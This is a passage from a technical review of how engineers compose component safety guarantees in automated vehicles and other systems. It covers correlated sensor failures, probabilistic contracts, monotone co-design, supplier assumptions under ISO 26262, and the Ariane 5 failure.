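The union bound suits parts that must all work. With redundant sensors, the car fails only if several sensors fail together. Multiplying their failure rates gives the joint failure rate only if the failures are independent. For example, if the camera and the laser sensor each misjudge the distance in 1% of encounters, and do so independently, both misjudge it in 0.01% of encounters, or one in 10,000.

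Now suppose that fog is present in 2% of encounters, and that each sensor fails in 40% of those and about 0.2% of the rest. Each still fails in 1% of encounters overall. But even if the two fail independently of each other within the fog, they fail together in

0.02 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.002 × 0.002 ≈ 0.32%

of encounters, about 32 times as often as the multiplication suggested. If fog always disabled both at once, the figure would be 0.8%. Without any knowledge of how the failures are related, the carmaker can claim only that both sensors fail together in at most 1% of encounters, the same limit as for one sensor.

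Fog is a realistic cause of such failures because it scatters light, which both sensors need. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe radar as highly resilient to bad weather, so adding it as a third sensor helps. But if the camera and the laser sensor both overestimate the distance, the braking car's program computes a median that is too high, even when the radar is right. Possenti and colleagues also found that earlier research had paid little attention to combined faults, so carmakers have little published data on how often sensors fail together.

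One response is to separate the sensors into independent channels, each able to drive the car alone. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated* (2020) argues for this design over merging camera, radar and laser data into a single picture, because mud on the camera lens can then spoil the whole picture. Separate channels solve that problem, but fog can still cause a camera channel and a channel that relies on a laser sensor to fail together.

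Separate neural networks may also make the same mistakes. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021) examined networks that viewed three-dimensional digits from different directions. The preliminary results suggested that engineers cannot assume that networks fail independently, even when they use different data. The findings don't apply directly to sensors as different as cameras and radar, so the carmaker would have to measure how often those sensors fail together in each kind of weather.

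### Worst cases and tests from different conditions

Adding up failure bounds can also make a system look worse than it is. Suppose the laser sensor fails in 2% of encounters in frost, when ice forms on its cover, and in 0.1% in a heatwave. The brakes fail to deliver their guaranteed deceleration in 0.2% of encounters in frost and 3% in a heatwave. The two worst figures add up to 5%, but frost and a heatwave never occur together. Adding the rates separately for each condition gives 2.2% in frost and 3.1% in a heatwave. The car therefore meets a 4% limit in both conditions, although the 5% total would have ruled it out.

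The working group at the 2024 Dagstuhl seminar recommended analysing the components' worst behaviour in combination. To do this, engineers need all suppliers to report failure rates for the same list of conditions. CUBICS already keeps a separate record for each situation, but nobody has yet evaluated it across several components.

A more dangerous mistake is to add bounds from tests that don't match how the assembled car behaves. Suppose the camera network fails on 2% of images taken within 20 metres of another vehicle and on 0.1% of the rest. If 10% of the supplier's test images are close-range, the measured failure rate is 0.29%. If the car's controller brakes late, 40% of the images might be close-range, which would raise the failure rate to 0.86%. A union bound that used the supplier's 0.29% would then be wrong, even though the supplier tested the network correctly.

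*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin et al., 2026) therefore insists that a component's probabilistic guarantee keep its assumptions about the distribution of inputs when engineers combine it with other guarantees. ScenicProver's rules satisfy this by requiring the bounds for all components to refer to the same distribution of traces. The tool ensures this for its own tests, which run in the simulated car, but not for figures the user enters. The 99% for the brakes, for example, might come from a test track with a different mix of speeds.

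The same rule limits how much evidence a carmaker can reuse after changing the controller. The proof about the median program remains valid because it covers every possible trace. The carmaker has to repeat the camera tests or show that the new controller does not put the camera in more difficult situations.

### Mixing Boolean and probabilistic statements

The Dagstuhl group found that fitting different kinds of evidence into one consistent argument was a significant challenge. According to Deshmukh and colleagues, the group called for "heterogeneous contracts" that combine Boolean and probabilistic elements, and noted that there was little research on them. A Boolean element is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the controller always orders full braking below the threshold".

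*A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) had already adapted contracts to inputs that vary randomly, so that engineers could analyse reliability one module at a time. But in November 2024, Blohm, Herber and Remke still found no established way to include statistical information in contracts. They also worked on the problem with Martin Fränzle, a member of the Dagstuhl group, in *Towards Probabilistic Contracts for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025).

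In *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts*, Hampus and Nyberg give a more general answer. They first define contracts, both probabilistic and non-probabilistic, for systems with inputs and outputs. They then develop the probabilistic version for continuous-time behaviour and add formal rules for proving that component contracts together imply the system's contract. Their example is also an emergency-braking system. Elsewhere, they give a typical requirement that such a theory has to express: the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 10,000 hours must be less than 0.05.

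ScenicProver more simply treats a Boolean guarantee as one that holds with probability 1. This allows proofs, tests and specifications to be combined in the same calculation, but it gives a supplier's unqualified promise the same weight as a checked proof. The carmaker can enter a lower probability instead. If the radar and the laser sensor each failed to meet their guarantees in up to 1% of scenes, the union bound would reduce the braking car's figure by up to 2 percentage points, from 94.59% to 92.59%.

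In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues still listed combining component evidence among the main unsolved problems. They argue that proofs, test statistics, simulation results and field observations differ in strength, and that engineers should not merge them into a single confidence score. ScenicProver partly meets this objection, since its assurance case lists the source of every number. But a regulator who reads only the 94.59% at the top of that case would not learn that it depends on two sensor specifications that the analysis never checked.

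## Designing components and their contracts together

On the wet road, the car needs 60 metres to stop from 20 m/s but can only detect a stationary vehicle within 50 metres. If the suppliers of the sensors and the brakes have already fixed their contracts, the carmaker can't assemble a car that is safe at that speed.

The carmaker can also pay twice for the same fix. Suppose it asks both suppliers to solve the problem. The sensor firm extends the range to 60 metres, and the brake firm raises its wet-road guarantee from 4 to 5 m/s². With the better brakes the car stops in 50 metres, so the car's guarantee doesn't need the longer range. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scalable Co-Design via Linear Design Problems* that optimising each subsystem alone can produce a system that is infeasible or far from the best available trade-offs.

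In co-design, engineers choose the components together with the interfaces between them, before any supplier's contract is final. If the system needs certification, they should also plan the safety evidence at this stage, because a component is of little use if nobody can show that it meets its contract.

### Lower speed or longer range

Suppose the brake firm cannot improve its brakes. The carmaker can then lower the car's speed or extend its detection range. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 4 m/s², the highest speed v at which the car stops within 50 metres satisfies

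0.5v + v²/8 = 50

which gives about 18 m/s (65 km/h). To keep driving at 20 m/s, the car needs a range of 60 metres.

Lowering the speed changes the controller's contract but not the sensor firm's. The controller must now keep the car at or below 18 m/s whenever the road may be wet, so it has to assume that some other component reports wet roads. A rain sensor isn't enough, because a road stays wet after the rain stops. The report also has to arrive before the car reaches the wet stretch, because a car that enters it at 20 m/s and slows gently at 2 m/s² has no guarantee for one second. The controller's danger threshold must change as well, since a car at 18 m/s needs 49.5 metres to stop on a wet road and only about 29 on a dry one. The carmaker could avoid these complications with a permanent limit of 65 km/h, but the car would be impractical on motorways.

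Extending the range changes the sensor firm's contract and probably the shared computer's too. Suppose the camera limits the range. A vehicle looks a sixth smaller at 60 metres than at 50, so the camera needs 1.2 times the resolution in each direction, or 1.44 times as many pixels, to show it in the same detail. If the network took 100 milliseconds per image and its processing time is proportional to the number of pixels, it now takes 144 milliseconds. The car travels another 0.9 metres in the extra time, so 60 metres is no longer enough. A longer range needs more pixels, which add more delay. The figures settle at a range of about 61 metres and a processing time of about 149 milliseconds, which the computer's supplier has to allow for.

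Such a loop doesn't always converge. Above about 129 km/h, with the same camera and computer on the same wet road, no range is long enough, because the vehicle covers any added range during the extra delay.

### Functionality, resources and feasibility

Andrea Censi introduced a general method for problems of this kind, monotone co-design, in 2015. The standard example is a battery that powers an actuator. The actuator has to lift the battery, so the battery's mass adds to the energy it must store, and engineers have to design the two parts together. Briat (2026) uses this example in *codesign-mcdp* to introduce a software library for the method.

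The method describes each component by the functionality it provides and the resources it requires. For example, the camera provides detection range and requires computing time. A pair (f, r) is feasible if the resources r are enough to provide the functionality f. The component's model, called a design problem, is the set of all feasible pairs.

"Monotone" means asking for less, or supplying more, never makes a feasible pair infeasible. If (f, r) is feasible, every pair (f′, r′) with f′ ≤ f and r′ ≥ r is also feasible. A camera that can detect a vehicle at 60 metres with 150 milliseconds of computing time can also detect one at 50 metres with 200 milliseconds.

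Engineers build the system's model from the component models with a few operations:

- **Series.** One component's functionality is another's resource, as when the computer provides the processing that the camera requires. The pair (f, r) is feasible if some intermediate amount m exists such that the camera can provide f with m and the computer can provide m with r.
- **Parallel.** Two components work side by side without interacting, and each must be feasible.
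- **Feedback.** A system requires something that it also provides, as in the battery and camera loops.

The result of each operation is also monotone, so engineers can solve a feedback loop by starting from the lowest possible requirement and raising it only as far as the components need. For the camera, the requirement rises from 58.0 metres to 60.7, 60.9 and then 61.0, where it stays. If the requirement rises without limit, or no option is left, the solver reports that the problem is infeasible.

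When several resources matter, there is usually no single best design. The solver returns the Pareto front, which is the set of feasible designs that can't be improved on one resource without getting worse on another. The carmaker might get a cheap design with a slow processor and an expensive one with a fast processor, and would have to choose between them on other grounds.

Some conditions can't be ranked by difficulty. *On Composable and Parametric Uncertainty in Systems Co-Design* (Huang, Furter and Zardini, 2025) gives the example of a clear night and a foggy day. They challenge a car's perception in different ways, and a design that suits one may do badly in the other. Monotone co-design allows for this because it needs only a partial order, in which two items may be incomparable. Engineers can therefore state a separate requirement for each condition. *Distributional Uncertainty and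 Adaptive Decision-Making in System Co-design* (Huang and Zardini, 2026) mentions 90% detection accuracy on sunny days and 80% on foggy days, with as little computing power as possible. A single score for "difficult weather" would not show that a design which passes in fog may still fail at night.

An integrator can use the contract quotient to calculate what one missing part must guarantee once the others are fixed. Co-design instead leaves several parts open and compares the possible combinations. Huang and Zardini note that optimisation with contracts is usually limited to finding the weakest component contract that works in a given environment.

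### A delivery drone

Both studies apply the method to a drone that delivers packages. The drone must complete a given number of missions at a given frequency and distance, and carry as much as possible for the lowest lifetime cost and weight. The model connects task management, perception, motors and batteries. The studies use weather only to explain the theory and don't include it in the problem they solve.

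There are three motors to choose from. The power they need, in watts, depends on the lift L in newtons.

| Motor | Cost | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 g | $50 | 1 + 2L² |
| 100 g | $100 | 2 + 1.5L² |
| 150 g | $150 | 3 + 1.5L² |

The 50-gram motor needs the least power for lifts below about 1.4 newtons, and the 100-gram motor needs the least above that. The 150-gram motor is never a best trade-off at these values, because the 100-gram motor gives the same lift with less mass, cost and power.

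The eight battery types differ more. Lithium cobalt oxide stores 195 watt-hours per kilogram but lasts only 750 charging cycles, while nickel-hydrogen stores 45 and lasts 20,000. The lighter lithium cobalt oxide battery reduces the lift needed on each flight, but a drone that flies thousands of missions has to replace it many times. The best motor therefore depends on the battery and the task, and the solution is a curve of lifetime cost against payload, with different combinations best at different points.

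### Uncertain parameters and choices made in stages

Real motors and batteries differ from their data sheets. Earlier versions of monotone co-design handled this with an optimistic and a pessimistic value for each parameter. Huang and Zardini shifted the drone's parameters by 5% in each direction and obtained two cost curves, but the curves don't describe any one drone because the solver picks the best parts for each curve separately. At a payload of 2,500 grams, the optimistic solution uses the 50-gram motor with a lithium cobalt oxide battery. A designer who buys these parts has no guarantee that the drone will work if the pessimistic values turn out to be right, because they may require the 100-gram motor.

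The 2025 study replaced the two extreme values with probability distributions. Huang and colleagues set the spread so that 90% of values would fall within 10% of the nominal figure. They assumed the designer chooses the battery type before knowing its exact properties and chooses the motor afterwards, and they drew 1,000 samples for each distribution of lifetime cost. Each uncertain parameter followed a bell curve, but the resulting cost distribution could have several peaks. At low payloads, nickel-metal hydride batteries had the lowest expected cost, but their costs also varied more, and some samples were very expensive. Two extreme values would not show how likely those expensive outcomes are.

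In the 2026 study, Huang and Zardini extended the theory to decisions made in stages. This required new mathematics because ordinary probability theory cannot assign probabilities to whole feasibility relations in a way that works with all the operations above. They used a framework that starts from random variables and derives measurable events from them.

Huang and Zardini then compared three ways of designing the drone. The designer can choose the motor and battery types before measuring anything, choose the motor first and the battery after measuring that motor, or choose both after measuring every option. At some payloads, waiting for measurements substantially reduced the expected lifetime cost. But the most expensive outcomes sometimes got worse, perhaps partly because the selection rule picked whichever option was most likely to be cheapest. Rare bad outcomes matter most for safety,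 so a carmaker would need a rule that limits them directly.

The same study shows how pessimistic a guarantee assembled from separate components can be. The drone had 30 uncertain values, each with a 90% chance of lying within 5% of its nominal figure. If they are independent, the chance that all 30 do so is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4.2%

so the composed bounds on lifetime cost were guaranteed to hold in only 4.2% of cases. In simulation, over 90% of the costs fell inside them, because a few parameters outside their ranges rarely push the total outside its bounds.

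Even the 4.2% figure assumes that the components' parameters vary independently. A hot day may affect motors and batteries together, as fog affects a camera and a laser sensor. Huang and Zardini recommend modelling such a cause explicitly as a shared parameter that feeds both components. They also take the distributions as given, so a wrong estimate of how parameters vary leads to a wrong result, however accurate the solver is.

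### Developing the safety argument with the design

Choosing between speed and range also means choosing between two safety arguments. *Contract-Based Design of Embedded Systems Integrating Nominal Behavior and Safety* (Kaiser, Weber et al., 2015) proposes using the same contracts for a system's normal function and its safety analysis, since engineers often use separate models for the two.

Their example is a simplified airbag that must receive its ignition current within 30 milliseconds of a crash. The system architect divides this time among the parts and negotiates with their suppliers about what is feasible. The crash sensor gets 20 milliseconds, and the controller and the ignition unit get 5 each. The architect can require an ignition command within 25 milliseconds of the crash, but the controller's supplier can't guarantee that, because it has no influence on the sensor. It can promise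 only to issue the command within 5 milliseconds of receiving the crash signal. If the sensor's supplier then finds that it needs 22 milliseconds, another supplier has to give up 2 milliseconds.

Safety engineers also use each guarantee to work out what could go wrong. Kaiser and colleagues ask what would happen if an output were missing, came when it shouldn't, or were too high, too low, too early or too late. If a failure would be dangerous, engineers add a safety mechanism with its own contract and repeat the analysis, since the mechanism can also fail or create new hazards.

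This analysis affects whether the carmaker should lower the braking car's speed or extend its camera's range. If it lowers the speed, the wet-road detector may fail to report a wet road. If it extends the range, the camera may see only 50 metres when it should see 60. Either failure leaves the car travelling at 20 m/s with 50 metres to stop, leading to the same collision. The carmaker should therefore prefer the component whose failures are rarer and whose supplier can demonstrate this. To decide, it needs at least a draft of both safety arguments.

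Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) argue in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* that engineers should develop the safety argument alongside the system from the start. In their experience, carmakers commonly treat it as a final task. Engineers then tend to build the argument around whatever evidence they have, and may discover too late that the design has to change.

Loba and colleagues illustrate their process with automated trucks that drive between logistics centres. The trucks' ODD excludes heavy snowfall, so the safety argument must show that a truck recognises heavy snow and responds safely. They start from a general template with claims that the truck measures each condition correctly and recognises when it has left its ODD. While adapting the template, they find that it lacks a claim that the truck then carries out its safe response. If the truck detects snowfall too poorly,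 the developers can restrict the ODD further or change the sensors. The example is a small demonstration, and they don't measure whether their process leads to safer vehicles or less rework.

### Safety and security on the same time budget

The controller's safety contract assumes that the distance the controller receives comes from the perception system. Someone who gained access to the car's internal network could break this assumption by sending a false distance of 80 metres. To prevent this, a security firm could have the perception system mark each message with a code that only it can produce, and have the controller check the code.

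Producing and checking the code takes time. At 18 m/s on the wet road, the car stops in 49.5 metres, which leaves half a metre to spare. The car covers that distance in 28 milliseconds, so if the security check took 30 milliseconds, the car would need slightly more than 50 metres and the guarantee would no longer hold. The carmaker would have to find a faster check, lower the speed limit slightly or ask for more range. If the safety and security teams wrote their contracts separately, the car could stop too late even if each contract was sound.

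The two also interact when messages go missing. A controller that discards every message with a wrong code will also discard genuine messages that were damaged on the way, so the security contract should limit how often this happens. If the car responds to missing messages by stopping, an attacker can halt it on a motorway by blocking them. A response that is acceptable for a rare random fault may be unacceptable if an attacker can trigger it at will. Test statistics are little help in judging this risk, because attackers don't choose their moments at random. Kaiser and colleagues define contracts that cover timing, accuracy and failures, and name systems that connect over insecure links as a subject for further research.

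### Why a feasible design may still be unsafe

A co-design solver establishes that a combination of parts works if the component models are correct, but it doesn't check the models. In Cai and colleagues' example, a robot gripper must apply a force of 100 newtons and have a workspace of 80 millimetres. Their solver found three corner designs on the curve of best trade-offs between cost and mass, ranging from $5,371 and 3.07 kg to $9,633 and 0.77 kg. If the component models are wrong, these designs may not meet the force and workspace requirements.

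The published formula limits the grip force to 400 newtons per kilogram of motor plus 0.6 newtons per dollar. It does not require the motor to have any mass, so the model accepts a weightless motor that costs about $167 and delivers the full 100 newtons. The middle design in the results seems to include such a motor, because it weighs 2.7429 kg, exactly the weight of aluminium fingers of the minimum length alone. The formula was deliberately simplified to demonstrate the algorithm, but the solver could not detect a missing motor.

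A solver can also introduce errors. To handle curved trade-offs quickly, Cai and colleagues enclose the feasible designs in a simpler shape with flat sides. If this shape contains no solution, the original model has none either. But the shape also includes some designs that are infeasible in the model, and an apparent optimum may be one of them. If the shape is known to lie within a distance ε of the true set, adding ε to every resource guarantees that the design is feasible in the original model. This margin does not protect against errors in the model itself, such as a wrong description of the motor.

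The assumption that more is never worse can also fail, for example when stronger brakes make the car's nose dip too far for the camera. The carmaker can restore monotonicity by listing the permitted dip as a separate resource that stronger brakes consume, but only if someone has noticed the effect. Briat cites research on problems that aren't monotone, but the library doesn't solve them.

After the solver finds a design, the carmaker still has to turn the design's figures into contracts and gather evidence for each one. For instance, it needs tests showing that the chosen camera detects vehicles at 61 metres, both at night and in rain.

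### Certification evidence as a design resource

These co-design studies minimise quantities such as money, mass and power, but none counts certification evidence or the cost of recertification as a resource. A solver could therefore select a camera that is $50 cheaper but needs an extra year of testing.

The theory would allow evidence to count as a resource, because a resource can be anything that engineers can at least partly rank. Engineers could model demonstrated reliability as the functionality and the number of test encounters as the resource. Different kinds of evidence would be incomparable, since no number of brake tests can replace a camera test.

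The cost of recertification is harder to include because it depends on what the carmaker has already certified. The same camera may be cheap to approve in one car and expensive in another. The cost also can't be assigned to each component separately, since changing one may mean retesting another. If the carmaker lowers the wet-road speed, it has to assess the new controller and the wet-road detector, and it may also have to repeat some camera tests because the car now approaches other vehicles differently. To compare the two options fairly, the carmaker would need to know which evidence each change invalidates, and the component models in these studies don't contain that information.

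## Keeping assumptions consistent across suppliers

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after lift-off, broke up and exploded. Its guidance units were practically the same as those on the earlier Ariane 4. Their supplier had followed the specification, but the specification did not include the Ariane 5's flight path.

### How Ariane 5 broke an old assumption

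Ariane 5 measured its orientation and movement with two identical units, one active and one on standby. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traced the loss of the rocket to a program in both units that aligned the sensors before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, keeping the program running let the launch team restart an interrupted countdown without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

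Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. The software in its active inertial reference unit failed while converting a value related to that speed to a signed 16-bit integer, because the value exceeded the maximum of 32,767. The unit then shut down its processor, as the specification required after any software error. The standby unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer interpreted diagnostic data in the active unit's last output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke apart.

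The engineers knew that such conversions could fail, and they protected four of the seven variables they had identified as at risk. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the computer, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Partners at several contractual levels jointly made this decision and agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification. The supplier tested the units rigorously, but never on that trajectory.

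The specification also did not state the software's operating limits. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wanted such a statement to be mandatory for every mission-critical device, because it would have revealed that the limits conflicted with the trajectory. Simulations of the complete flight could have revealed the conflict too, but the engineers had replaced the real guidance units with software models. The board accepted their technical reasons for the replacement but saw a "definite risk" in treating equipment as validated by its own qualification or by earlier use on Ariane 4.

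### Components developed without a vehicle

A radar firm that wants to sell one unit to several carmakers has to develop it without a specification for any particular vehicle. ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, lets suppliers develop such a unit as a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes how a vehicle will use the element, derives safety requirements from those assumptions, and develops and tests the element against those requirements. The integrator must later establish whether the assumptions are true of its own vehicle.

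Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) separates assumptions of use, such as timing limits and safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle, from assumptions about the environment, such as electrical characteristics and communication protocols. The supplier also provides a safety manual that explains how to integrate, configure and test the element. For the braking car, the radar's manual might require that the vehicle ahead be at least 1.5 metres wide, that the controller be able to tolerate an error of one metre, and that another component detect mud on the radar. The carmaker would find that motorcycles are too narrow to meet the first condition, and might find that nobody is responsible for the third.

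A certificate for the radar does not remove this work. Design & Reuse's *Fundamentals of Semiconductor ISO 26262 Certification* says that firms in the supply chain must assess each vendor's product themselves, taking the documented assumptions into account. The radar firm may have to do the same for its chips. If it cannot meet one of the chip maker's assumptions itself, it has to pass that assumption on to the carmaker, who may never have dealt with the chip maker.

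### One component in two wheel loaders

ISO 26262 lists the information that an integrator needs but gives little guidance on how to record and check the assumptions. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, fill this gap with a three-phase process based on strong and weak contracts:

1. Before development, the supplier writes preliminary contracts and matches each assumed safety requirement to at least one of them.
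2. During development and testing, it replaces the target values with measured ones and attaches the evidence. If a guarantee comes from a test, the test conditions become its assumptions.
3. The integrator compares the assumed requirements with the real ones, checks the contracts' assumptions against the rest of the system, and builds a safety argument from the contracts that hold.

They demonstrated the process on software that moves the lifting arm of a wheel loader, a construction machine, to a stored position. The arm could injure someone by moving unexpectedly, and leaking hydraulic oil could catch fire. The software had six safety requirements and six contracts, three strong and three weak.

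One weak contract guarantees that the arm stops within 0.04 radians (about 2.3 degrees) of the stored position. It assumes errors of at most 0.02 radians from the angle sensor and 0.01 from the arm's movement, and allows 0.01 for the software's command. These add up to exactly 0.04, so a slightly less accurate sensor would break the guarantee.

The researchers then installed the component in two machines from the same product line:

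| | Giant loader | Small loader |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Closed construction sites | Often public places |
| Time to raise a full load | About 10 seconds | About 5 seconds |
| Speed above which automatic positioning switches off | 20 km/h | 10 km/h |
| Stopping accuracy | Not needed for safety | Needed for safety |
| Contract for stopping accuracy | Not met | Met, with a better angle sensor and a check on the stored position |

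The giant loader did not need the accuracy contract because an inaccurate stop was not dangerous on a closed site. Neither machine met another weak contract, which required that the sensor signal and stored position never have wrong values. Meeting it would have been too expensive on the small loader, so that machine's accuracy argument relied on the other contract.

A strong contract covers the timer that stops the arm if it takes too long to rise, which may indicate a leak. The timer must be set to between 1 and 1.2 times the normal raising time, so 10 to 12 seconds on the giant loader and about 5 to 6 on the small one. An engineer who copied the giant loader's setting to the small one would let a leak there continue about twice as long. Checking the contract would reveal this mistake only if somebody had entered the small loader's own raising time.

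This case shows that one set of contracts can support different safety arguments for two machines. It is a weaker test of cooperation between firms, because the same researchers developed the component and carried out both integrations. Šljivo and colleagues also assume that the rest of the machine already has contracts. People still have to match the assumed requirements to the real ones.

### Agreeing who does what

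When a carmaker orders a component for a particular car, it can coordinate with the supplier from the start. ISO (2018) requires the two firms to have a Development Interface Agreement, which sets out their responsibilities from concept to decommissioning and the documents they will exchange. The requirement applies at every level of the supply chain, but not to off-the-shelf components developed out of context. For these, the safety manual may be the carmaker's only source of information about the supplier's assumptions.

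According to a summary from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, the agreement must record each side's safety manager, the jointly set safety targets, and the departments or people assigned to each activity. The standard does not prescribe how to divide the technical work. A supplier could even carry out the hazard analysis, but closer cooperation may expose confidential information (Automotive SPIN, 2021).

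*Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management* (Frese, Hatebur and colleagues, 2018) describes how Ford could manage a driver-assistance system with a camera, a radar, brakes and an engine. For each document, the development interface agreement states who writes it, when it is due, and whether the other side receives it or may only read it at the supplier's premises. The agreement also sets the depth of review, from a spot check to full approval. The process adds a shared document list, a record of which milestones depend on each other, and a sheet that tracks progress.

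Most of these measures ensure that a document exists and that somebody has reviewed it, but one also checks whether the supplier understood the safety requirements. Ford's assessors can compare each requirement they gave the supplier with the supplier's own version. They then check only samples of the more detailed requirements. Frese and colleagues report successful pilot projects in chassis electronics and driver assistance, but don't say how many misunderstandings were found.

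### Four ways for assumptions to conflict

Firms can use the same word for different things. Suppose the camera firm's contract excludes heavy rain, defined as more than 10 millimetres an hour, while the carmaker's rain sensor reports heavy rain only above 25. At 15 millimetres an hour, the car still relies on the camera although the guarantee no longer applies. Ruiz López, in *A Harmonized Compositional Assurance Approach for Safety-Critical Systems*, found that standards define even a basic engineering term like "component" differently. A database can be a component under the avionics standard DO-297, while the definition in ISO 26262 mentions only hardware parts and software units.

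Numbers can be ambiguous too, because they depend on units, timing and reference points. Suppose the car relies on its camera alone and orders full braking when a stationary vehicle is 35 metres away, exactly the distance it needs to stop from 20 m/s on a dry road. The controller firm measures from the front bumper, but the camera firm measures from the lens, two metres further back. The car begins to react with 33 metres left and hits the vehicle at about 5.7 m/s (20 km/h). If the camera also labels each reading with the time when its network finished, 100 milliseconds after it took the image, the car is another two metres closer than the reading indicates and hits the vehicle at 8 m/s (29 km/h).

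ODD descriptions may set different boundaries, which is easy to spot when a camera is approved up to 100 km/h and a car up to 120 km/h, but harder when the difference involves a condition that nobody listed. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes in ASAM OpenODD, an industry format for ODDs. In restrictive mode, anything unlisted is outside the domain, and in permissive mode it is inside. The braking car's ODD covers dry weather and rain and excludes snowfall, but it does not mention fog. A camera firm could read the description as restrictive and never test in fog, while the carmaker reads it as permissive and lets the car drive there.

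Requirements for safety, security and timing can conflict even when everyone understands them. Suppose the safety contract requires a new distance reading every 100 milliseconds, while the security contract requires the camera to restart and check its software whenever it detects tampering. If the restart takes two seconds, a car moving at 20 m/s travels 40 metres without a reading, which is farther than it needs to stop. Motional's *Yours, Mine and Ours* explains that the car security standard ISO/SAE 21434 requires a separate cybersecurity interface agreement, so different teams may have negotiated the two contracts. The firms would have to agree on a trade-off between the requirements, because a shared dictionary would not resolve the conflict.

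### Why matching interfaces can hide different meanings

Engineers often check that two components fit together by comparing the types of data they exchange. In the braking car, the camera sends a distance in metres as a decimal number, and the controller is designed to receive one. The check passes even if one component measures from the bumper and the other from the lens. Ariane 5's main computer likewise accepted a diagnostic pattern as flight data.

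Contracts can be formally compatible and still have this problem, because the calculation treats variables with the same name in two contracts as the same quantity. If the firms measure "distance" from different points, the calculation can show that the car stops in time when it does not.

A data type rarely specifies everything that a learned component's output means. For example, a neural network that processes camera images might give a detected vehicle a score of 0.9. The firm building the controller may assume that such detections are correct 90% of the time, even though nobody may have compared the scores with actual error rates. Zheng and colleagues want an interface to specify the vocabulary, coordinate system, units, period of validity and form of uncertainty. They also want it to define what the component sends when it doesn't know, so that the controller does not treat a missing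 detection as an empty road.

Schuler, in *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, proposes "seam contracts" that attach much of this information to the data and give each set of rules a version number. Software could check some of it directly, such as the age of a reading. But a retrained network can send data in the same format with different errors, which only statistical tests would show. Schuler has defined the idea and planned an evaluation as part of a doctoral project, but has not yet built the tool or tested it.

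### An autonomous car with undisclosed components

Checking meanings is harder when a supplier will not show how its component works. Burgio, Ferrando and Villani (2024), in *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving*, examine this problem using a Citroën Mehari they equipped for research. Cameras in the car monitor the driver for drowsiness and distraction, and others monitor the road. Smart cameras on poles in a test area in Modena detect pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, predict their movements and send the data over the mobile network. A central computer decides whether to warn the driver, brake or carry out a more complex manoeuvre.

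Each step in the driver-monitoring software has a speed in frames per second and a nominal accuracy. The researchers wrote this software themselves and could inspect and adjust all of it. They expect that in a commercial car, different companies would supply most such modules as black boxes. The integrator would then have to work out the accuracy of the whole system from figures that each company measured in its own way. The researchers list this as an open challenge.

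Burgio and colleagues propose that every supplier publish its component's contract, whether or not it discloses the design, so that engineers can verify the integration on paper. This would not show that the components keep their contracts, so they would add monitors to check that while the car drives. Ordinary monitors work with definite facts, but a driver-monitoring system may predict with some confidence that the driver will fall asleep in five minutes. They leave applying these methods to the car for future work, so their study documents the problem without testing the solution.

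### What firms have tried

A common vocabulary is the most direct remedy for the problem in the rain example. ASAM OpenODD sorts conditions into scenery, environment and moving objects, in a format readable by both people and computers. A 2025 British guide, listed by Loba and colleagues, explains how to implement ISO 34503, the international ODD standard. Firms still use different formats, so Skoglund and colleagues propose a formal language that would keep ODDs consistent and traceable, and illustrate it with one automotive example. A common format would make the camera firm state its rain limit in millimetres per hour only if the format had a field for that limit, and the two firms' figures would be comparable only if they measured rain over the same period.

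Carmakers already cooperate on shared software. *Software-Defined Vehicle Ecosystems in Transformation* (Hietala, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 25 studies, describes industry groups such as AUTOSAR and COVESA, which work on common standards so that software from different firms can work together. Eclipse S-CORE is an open-source project to build basic vehicle software that competitors can share. However, each manufacturer still typically has its own software architecture. Shared platforms can standardize how a distance reading is sent through the car, but the firms still have to agree on what it measures.

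Machine-readable contracts let a computer repeat the consistency check after every change. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) applies them to an emergency-braking system with a safety supervisor, a model of the vehicle's response and a component that predicts the distance to an obstacle. The contracts use a restricted form of temporal logic, a language for describing how values change over time. To predict the distance one second ahead, the example subtracts the distance the car will travel from the measured distance:

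z = d − Δt · v

If d is 20 metres and the car travels at 8 m/s, z is 12 metres. If the camera measured d from its lens, the real distance from the bumper would be 10 metres, but the computer would not detect the error. Two of the example's distance thresholds come from earlier work and its other values are illustrative, so the example demonstrates the calculation but not its use by suppliers.

An independent assessor who had seen both the camera firm's test images and the carmaker's ODD could ask why there were no images of fog, a gap that a computer would miss. Avionics has an established way of dividing such work. Under DO-297, the supplier of a computing module states its "usage domain", the characteristics and limits within which others may use it, and the firm responsible for the platform validates the supplier's data. Ruiz López notes that even then, a module can gain acceptance only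 as part of a particular aircraft or engine programme, or a project to modify one. The assessor's work therefore reduces the integrator's but cannot replace it.

Suppliers can also let customers check evidence without handing over the design. Under a template from the VDA, the German car industry association, the supplier delivers a short version of the cybersecurity case that summarises the evidence and explains why the remaining risk is reasonable. The customer reads the full version at the supplier's premises. Ford's pilot projects used a process that allows on-site reading of safety documents. However, a visitor with a day to read thousands of pages may well miss an assumption, and the customer cannot search the documents later when something changes.

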